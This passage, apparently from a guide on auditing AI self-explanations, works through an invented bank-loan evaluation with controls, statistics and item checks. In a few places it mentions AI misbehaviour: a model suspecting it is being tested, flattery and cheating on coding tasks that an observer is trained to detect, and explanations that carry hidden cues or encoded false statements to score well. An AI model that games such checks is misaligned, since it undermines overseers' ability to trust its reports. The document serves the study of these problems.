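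Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found better evidence against text inversion when they studied whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. They kept the prompts the same and changed the model's activations. Descriptions mentioned testing more often when the researchers added a direction associated with being tested, and less often when they subtracted it. This happened even on exams where the model's own answers never mentioned a test. A describer that only recovered the prompt would not have changed its reports. The result shows that the descriptions respond to the model's state, but not that the model suspects a test whenever a description mentions one.

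Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 question wordings, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Li and colleagues had found the opposite with factual questions.

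The descriptions may have brought out knowledge that Qwen could not otherwise express. But the autoencoder had learned its initial style of description from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it may also have learned to make inferences that Qwen would not make on its own. Training a describer on the same examples, with text in place of activations, would help tell these explanations apart. The choice of baseline matters even more for practical oversight, because Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen with the descriptions.

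## Building and auditing a protocol from start to finish

Evaluators often don't realize they needed a control until they have collected their results. The evaluation below includes its controls from the start. The evaluation and all figures about the bank are invented. The bank has replaced its classifier with a language model that approves or rejects loan applications and writes a short explanation of each decision. The bank wants to know whether staff could use these explanations to predict the model's other decisions.

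### The claim and the questions

Before drafting any items, the evaluator writes down the claim the test should support: "The model's explanation of one decision helps a reader predict its decision on a similar application better than the first decision alone would." A second, more ambitious claim is that the model's own explanation helps more than another model's explanation of the same decision. The evaluator also decides in advance that the bank can ignore differences of less than 2 percentage points.

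The claim determines the type of question. Asking simulators to name the decision that the explanation explains would invite copying, so each item asks about a second application. The evaluator builds the items in five steps:

1. Draw pairs of real applications that differ in one or two details. Editing the details instead can produce impossible people. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier editing method on medical records, it produced a patient in her thirties whose menopause had begun at 40 or later.
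2. Describe every application with the same template, which a program fills in, so that no writer can hint at the result.
3. Run the target model once on the first application to get a decision and an explanation. Run it ten times on the second, and take the more common decision as the correct answer.
4. Sort the pairs into four groups: approved twice, rejected twice, approved then rejected, and rejected then approved. Draw 250 pairs at random from each group, for 1,000 questions in all.
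5. Use each application in only one item, so that no item gives away the answer to another.

With these groups, always answering "reject" scores 50%, and so does repeating the first decision. Mayne and colleagues balanced the correct diagnoses and outcomes in their datasets, not the target model's answers. The balance of those answers matters here, and a target model can give the same answer to nearly every case even when the dataset is balanced.

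The random draw in step 4 prevents anyone from choosing pairs that make the answer obvious, a risk that remained in CHIVE. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* similarly drew each second question at random from those about the same passage. The evaluator should also match the four groups on the number and kind of details that differ. Otherwise, a large difference between two applications could itself signal that the decision changed.

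Balancing makes the test less like daily work. If the model's decision changes in only one in ten similar pairs in the bank's files, a test in which it changes in half of them will not show how accurate staff would be at work. The evaluator can estimate their accuracy at work by weighting the results for the four groups by how often each group occurs in the files.

### Simulators and controls

The main simulator is a language model of moderate ability. After a pilot on separate items, the evaluator fixes the simulator's version, prompt and settings, and requires it to answer every question. The simulator comes from a different model family than the models whose explanations it reads, because Mayne and colleagues noticed that a Gemma simulator seemed to favour explanations from Gemma models. It also has no access to the target model because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, a predictor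 that could edit the input and run the target again would be running the experiment rather than predicting its result.

The simulator answers each question four times, in separate conversations. It always sees both applications and the first decision.

| What else the simulator sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.79 |
| A shuffled explanation, written for another applicant with the same first decision | 0.70 |
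| A swapped explanation, in which another model explains the same decision on the same application | 0.775 |

The swapped control requires another model that reached the same decision, so it excludes applications on which the target model disagrees with every other model. The target model's own explanation might be most useful for those applications. The evaluator should report how many are excluded.

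The test also needs trial runs with known results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method by Kaplan that used a null test, which compared two samples from the same model, and a set of known positive controls. For the bank's null test, the evaluator would run the condition without explanations twice and check that the scores agree. For the positive control, the evaluator could replace the target model with a short program that rejects anyone with more than two late payments, and give the simulator that rule as the explanation. If the simulator still makes many mistakes, it cannot use even a perfect explanation, so a low score for the real ones would mean little.

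A finding that explanations don't help is convincing only if the evaluator tried hard to make them work. Before concluding that their three tools did not help, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each one.

### Which claim each comparison supports

The normalized gains are:

own explanation: (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30

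another model's explanation: (0.775 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.075 / 0.30 = 0.25

**Own explanation against none.** The simulator makes 210 mistakes with the explanations, compared with 300 without them. This supports the first claim.

Shuffled explanations and no explanations produced equal scores, which suggests that the gain does not come from the length, the tone or general remarks about lending. But two opposite effects could also cancel out. General remarks might correct 40 predictions while details about the wrong applicant make 40 others wrong. An empty explanation, which gives no specific reasons, would test the effect of generic text without misleading details.

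Compared with giving no explanation, giving the other model's explanations provides 0.075 of the 0.09 gain, or 83%. Most of the gain is therefore available from a model that happens to agree with the decision.

**Comparing the target's own explanation with another model's** is the only comparison that bears on the second claim, but it cannot establish that the target has privileged information, because the other model has never learned from the target's behaviour.

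A comparison is fairer if the outside model is trained too. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role, and trained two larger outside models on the same data about Qwen. On five tests of detecting behaviour such as flattery and cheating on coding tasks, the Qwen observer's AUROC averaged 0.907, while the outsiders averaged 0.684 and 0.647. The paper treats this as evidence of privileged access. But a more capable outside model that read the same transcripts without this training scored 0.828, so the trained outsiders may simply have been poor at the task.

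None of the four comparisons shows that an explanation names the true cause of a decision.

### How certain the differences are

The simulator answered the same questions in every condition, so the evaluator can compare the conditions question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this *paired* analysis because some questions are easy or hard in both conditions, and pairing removes that shared variation from the comparison. The results for the two kinds of explanation are:

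| | Right with the other model's explanation | Wrong with the other model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the model's own** | 732 | 58 |
| **Wrong with the model's own** | 43 | 167 |

The two conditions disagree on 101 questions, or about 10%. The model's own explanations win 58 of these and lose 43, which gives the difference of 15 questions, or 1.5 points. If d is the share of questions on which the conditions disagree, δ the difference in accuracy and n the number of questions, the standard error is

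√((d − δ²) / n) = √((0.101 − 0.015²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.010

or about 1 point. The 95% confidence interval extends about 2 points either side of the difference, from −0.5 to 3.5 points. It includes zero, so the test does not support the second claim. It also includes differences larger than the 2 points that the bank cares about, so the test does not show that the two kinds of explanation are equally good. An unpaired analysis of the same scores would have a standard error of 1.8 points.

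The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. Suppose the model's own explanations correct 150 wrong predictions and turn 60 right ones wrong. The 9-point gain then has a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval of about 6 to 12 points.

To claim that shuffled explanations have no effect, the evaluator has to rule out differences large enough to matter, even if the measured difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests, which check whether all plausible differences are smaller than a limit fixed in advance. Suppose the measured difference is zero, and the shuffled and no-explanation conditions disagree on 8% of questions. The standard error is then 0.9 points, and the 90% interval normally used in these tests extends about 1.5 points either side of zero. This is within the 2-point limit, so the evaluator can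 report that shuffled explanations make no practically important difference.

#### How many questions the test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.015²) / 0.015² ≈ 3,500 questions

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 1,000 questions, the chance of detecting this difference is about one in three. The smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection is then 2.8 points. In one of Miller's examples, which uses different assumptions, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 970 questions.

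Asking the simulator each question several times reduces only the noise that comes from randomness in its answers. In another of Miller's examples, a second answer per question cuts the variance by a third, and even unlimited answers would cut it by no more than two thirds in total. Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness setting, because this changes the behaviour under study and can make the result depend more on which questions the evaluator picked.

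These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Asking four questions about each explained application saves effort but breaks this assumption, because one bad explanation can spoil all four answers. If the differences for the same application have a correlation of 0.2, the test needs 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many questions, or about 5,600. The correction was larger on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, where Miller found a standard error of 1.34 after allowing for the grouping and 0.44 without it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

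The Python library *evalci* (2026), for example, can do both the paired and the grouped calculations. Its methods are decades old, so evaluators have little excuse for omitting them.

### A panel of simulators and rules that never read the explanation

The evaluator repeats the test with a weaker and a stronger simulator.

| Simulator | Without explanation | With own explanation | Normalized gain |
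|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Main | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Strong | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The average gain would hide how much less the strong simulator benefits. A panel of simulators can still rank target models fairly consistently when their gains differ in size. In Mayne and colleagues' study, five simulators ranked 18 target models with an agreement score of 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. But the bank's readers are people, so it would also need to test some of its staff.

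Simple rules that never read the explanation show what the simulator's baseline consists of. The evaluator tries four of them on the bank's questions:

- Always answering "reject" scores 0.50.
- Repeating the first decision scores 0.50.
- Approving the second applicant if their income is higher than the first applicant's, and otherwise rejecting them, scores 0.64.
- A classifier trained on 5,000 other pairs, with both applications and the first decision but no explanation, scores 0.76.

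The first two results confirm that the answers are balanced. The third suggests that common sense about lending could account for much of the simulator's 0.70. The fourth shows that someone with long experience of the model's decisions could do better than the simulator without any explanation, so the explanations might help a new employee more than an experienced one.

A fifth rule tests for leakage. It is a classifier trained on the explanation and the first decision, without access to the second application. It scores 0.58 in the bank's test, which is too high to ignore. The explanations might contain a cue, but there is also an innocent reason for this score, discussed below under over-control.

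### Checking individual items

Exam boards routinely calculate two statistics for each question. *Difficulty* is the share of students who answer it correctly, so a high value means an easy question. *Discrimination* is the correlation between success on the question and success on the rest of the test. A question that strong students miss and weak students get right has negative discrimination, often because the answer key is wrong or the wording misleads students who know the subject.

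*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculated these statistics for AI models on MMLU. One question had a discrimination of 0.84. Two others had values near zero or below, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them.

Item discrimination usually measures whether an item separates strong simulators from weak ones, but an explanation test needs items that separate good explanations from bad ones. To check this, the evaluator can run each item with an explanation known to be informative and with an empty one, using a dozen or more simulators. If the simulators do equally well with both, the item contributes little to the score. If they do better with the empty one, someone should read the item to find out why.

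Distractors need checking too. The bank's questions have only one wrong answer each, so the evaluator checks whether mistakes lean in one direction, such as predicting too many changes. In questions with more options, a distractor that no simulator chooses is probably implausible. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* took its distractors from four other models' responses to the same prompt, so each option was something a model might plausibly do, and the task was to identify what this particular model would do.

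A language model's estimates of these statistics can't replace a trial. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that language models struggled to identify the hard items in a large reading and writing test, and that GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) cites earlier findings that models posing as students make different errors from real students. These problems matter less when the simulators are AI models, because the evaluator can give them the items directly.

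#### How well automated flaw review works

Reading 1,000 items takes people a long time, so the evaluator may want a language model to look for flaws first. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, reviewed 14 reports on such tools and found that high accuracy often hides poor detection. SAQUET, a tool that Moore helped develop, checked 271 exam questions against 19 rules, and 94.13% of its 5,149 judgments matched human labels. But the human reviewers had found only 356 violations, so a tool that always answered "no flaw" would have scored 93.09%.

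Tools detect some flaws much better than others. The *F1 score* is 1 if a tool finds every flaw without false alarms and 0 if it finds none. Across subjects, SAQUET scored 0.91 to 1.00 at finding "none of the above", but 0 to 0.46 at finding questions with more than one correct answer. In another study in the review, GPT-4 found 12 of the 44 flaws experts had identified in dental questions, including all 7 duplicates but only 1 of 23 off-topic questions.

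Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than GPT-4, had a similar problem. When Balepur and colleagues compared models with human reviewers, Gemini had an F1 score of 0.66 on items from AI benchmarks and 0.39 on items from student exams. Its accuracy on the exam items was 86%, lower than the 93% it would have got by always answering "no flaw". Today's models may do better, but an evaluator needs to measure the reviewer's performance on the items being reviewed.

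One way is to plant flawed items. The evaluator writes 60 extra items that do not count towards the score, ten for each of six flaws:

- The explanation names the second decision.
- The question's wording gives away the answer.
- The two applications are identical.
- The explanation is long when the second decision is "reject" and short when it is "approve".
- The recorded answer is wrong.
- The explanation belongs to another applicant.

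Suppose the automated reviewer catches 50 of the 60 but misses the ten in which the explanation's length encodes the answer, because it reads one item at a time and the pattern appears only across many items. The evaluator then adds a simple rule that predicts the answer from the explanation's length.

Planted flaws are often more obvious than natural ones, and Moore and Diana warn that planted flaws cannot be used to measure how often a reviewer wrongly flags ordinary items. They recommend that experts also check some unflagged items. Suppose the reviewer flags 80 of the bank's 1,000 items and experts confirm flaws in 48 of them. The experts then read 100 of the 920 unflagged items and find flaws in 3. That suggests the reviewer missed about 28 flawed items in all, but the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 78.

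Disagreement with the answer key can also help identify defective questions. In a pharmacology exam study in the same review, two models agreed on an answer that differed from the key for 35.3% of the defective questions and about 7% of the others. In the bank's test, a question that every simulator gets wrong should be reviewed, but the cause may be a misleading explanation, in which case the item is working as it should.

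Repaired items also need to be checked. In another study, an automatic system revised 20 economics questions, and experts judged 17 of them flawless, but only 14 still tested the intended content. If the evaluator changes an application in the bank's test, the target model has to decide on it again, because even a small change in wording could alter the decision.

### Diagnosing common patterns

The table lists patterns the controls may produce. Several have more than one possible cause, so the last column gives a way to narrow down the causes.

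| Pattern of results | Likely flaw | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The positive control scores poorly | The simulator, prompt or scoring is at fault | Fix this before interpreting anything else |
| Repeating the first decision scores far above 50% | The model's decision rarely changes between the two applications | Rebalance the four groups |
| The score is high without explanations, and explanations add little | The simulator can do the task itself, or the questions contain cues | Try simple rules on the questions, then use harder pairs |
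| Shuffled explanations help as much as the model's own | Generic text or format produces the gain | Try empty explanations of the same length |
| Shuffled explanations score far below no explanation | They contradict the first decision or mislead the simulator | Shuffle only among applicants with the same first decision |
| Another model's explanations help as much as the model's own | The gain is not specific to the target model, or the test is too small to tell | Check the confidence interval, then add questions or drop the claim |
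| The explanation predicts the second decision without the second application | The explanation leaks the answer, or it conveys something true about the first case | Reword it, then change its meaning |
| Weak simulators gain and strong ones do not | The explanation supplies general knowledge that strong simulators already have | Report each simulator separately |
| Strong simulators do worse with explanations | The explanations contain confident false details | Read the items that they spoiled |
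| The gain disappears on new questions | Someone tuned the method or the prompt to the old questions | Keep the new result and retire the old questions |

### Over-control

A good explanation is supposed to predict the answer, so an evaluator who finds many cues and removes everything that predicts the answer would remove the best explanations too.

The rule that scored 0.58 in the bank's test is an example. It predicted the second decision using only the explanation and the first decision. The evaluator reads the explanations and finds that some describe the first decision as close. Close decisions are more likely to change when a detail changes, so the phrase "this was a close decision" works like a cue, but it also gives the reader true and useful information about the model. Deleting it would penalise the model for expressing uncertainty.

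Two changes to the explanation help separate these cases. First, the evaluator can reword it while keeping its meaning, for example by changing "a close decision" to "nearly went the other way". The gain should shrink if it depends on a stock phrase rather than on the meaning. The evaluator can also change the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible, for example by changing "more than two late payments" to "more than five". If the simulator's predictions stay the same, it was not using the number. Neither change is conclusive, because a code can also consist of false statements that survive rewording, as happened with natural language autoencoders.

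Discarding items is riskier than testing them. If the evaluator dropped every item that the explanation-only rule gets right, even random guessing would remove about 500 of the 1,000 items, and a better rule would also remove the items with the clearest explanations.

Dropping the items that the simulator gets right without an explanation can make useless explanations look helpful. Suppose the simulator guesses on 200 questions and gets about 100 wrong. If the evaluator keeps only those 100 and adds useless explanations, the simulator will guess again and get about 50 right. The explanations will seem to have raised its accuracy from 0 to 50%. An evaluator who wants harder questions should select them with one set of answers and measure the baseline with a fresh set.

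Removing flawed items can also change the result of a comparison. Balepur and colleagues ranked ten models on 12 benchmarks, then removed all items with two or more writing flaws. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first place and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random changed the ranking less. Moore and Diana point out that the remaining items may also differ in content and difficulty, so the new ranking is not necessarily more accurate. It is safest to report the results with and without the doubtful items, as Karvonen and colleagues did for CHIVE.

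### Reusing items and scores

A test can lose its value after publication. Balepur and colleagues found 45% of a sample of MMLU questions online, and the models they tested answered 85% of those correctly, compared with 75% of the rest. But exposure does not always raise scores, since accuracy was higher on the online questions in only four of their 12 benchmarks.

Explanation tests are partly protected from leakage because the correct answer is whatever the target model does, so a new target model brings new answers. But a simulator trained on published items can learn how the evaluator selects questions, and developers can learn what kind of explanation scores well.

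Using the same questions repeatedly to compare methods tends to inflate the winner's score, even if nobody trains on the questions. Suppose the bank tries 20 explanation methods on the same 1,000 questions and picks the one that scores highest. If all 20 are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the winner will on average look nearly 2 points better than it is. Testing the winner on a fresh set of questions would reveal this.

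The risk is greatest when a prediction score becomes a training reward. Mayne and colleagues suggest using the normalized gain as a reward, and Hase and Potts rewarded reasoning that helped a simulator. Such training can teach a model to describe itself more accurately, or just to write text that helps this particular simulator. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs questions unlike those in training. Hase and Potts trained on six kinds of planted hint and held out another six for testing.

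*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* provides some evidence that training an observer to predict a model's behaviour can also help it detect misbehaviour. It rewarded the observer for correctly predicting what the model would do, using counterfactual and multiple-choice questions, then measured how well the observer detected misbehaviour in transcripts. When the observer reasoned before answering, this training raised its average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823. The test differed enough from the training that learning the format of the reward questions is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

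The bank should therefore keep a second set of questions sealed until it has chosen a method. If it trains the model on the score, it should also use simulators that were not involved in the training and repeat all the controls, because the model's explanations may contain new cues after training even if its earlier ones passed.

### Reporting checklist

A report on an explanation test should include:

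- the claim, and the smallest difference that matters, both fixed before the test;
- how the evaluator chose the questions, who knew the results at the time, and how many items dropped out at each stage;
- the balance of answers, and how often the target model's decision changed between the two inputs;
- the version, prompt and settings of every simulator, with separate scores for each;
- accuracy without explanations, with the model's own, with shuffled ones and with another model's, alongside the normalized gains;
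- the scores of simple rules that never read the explanation;
- paired differences with confidence intervals, adjusted for questions that share an explained case;
- the results of the null test, the positive control and the planted flaws;
- results with and without any items removed after the test;
- whether anyone had used the questions, or scores from them, to choose or train the method;
- the answers to every item in every condition, released unless the questions need to stay secret.
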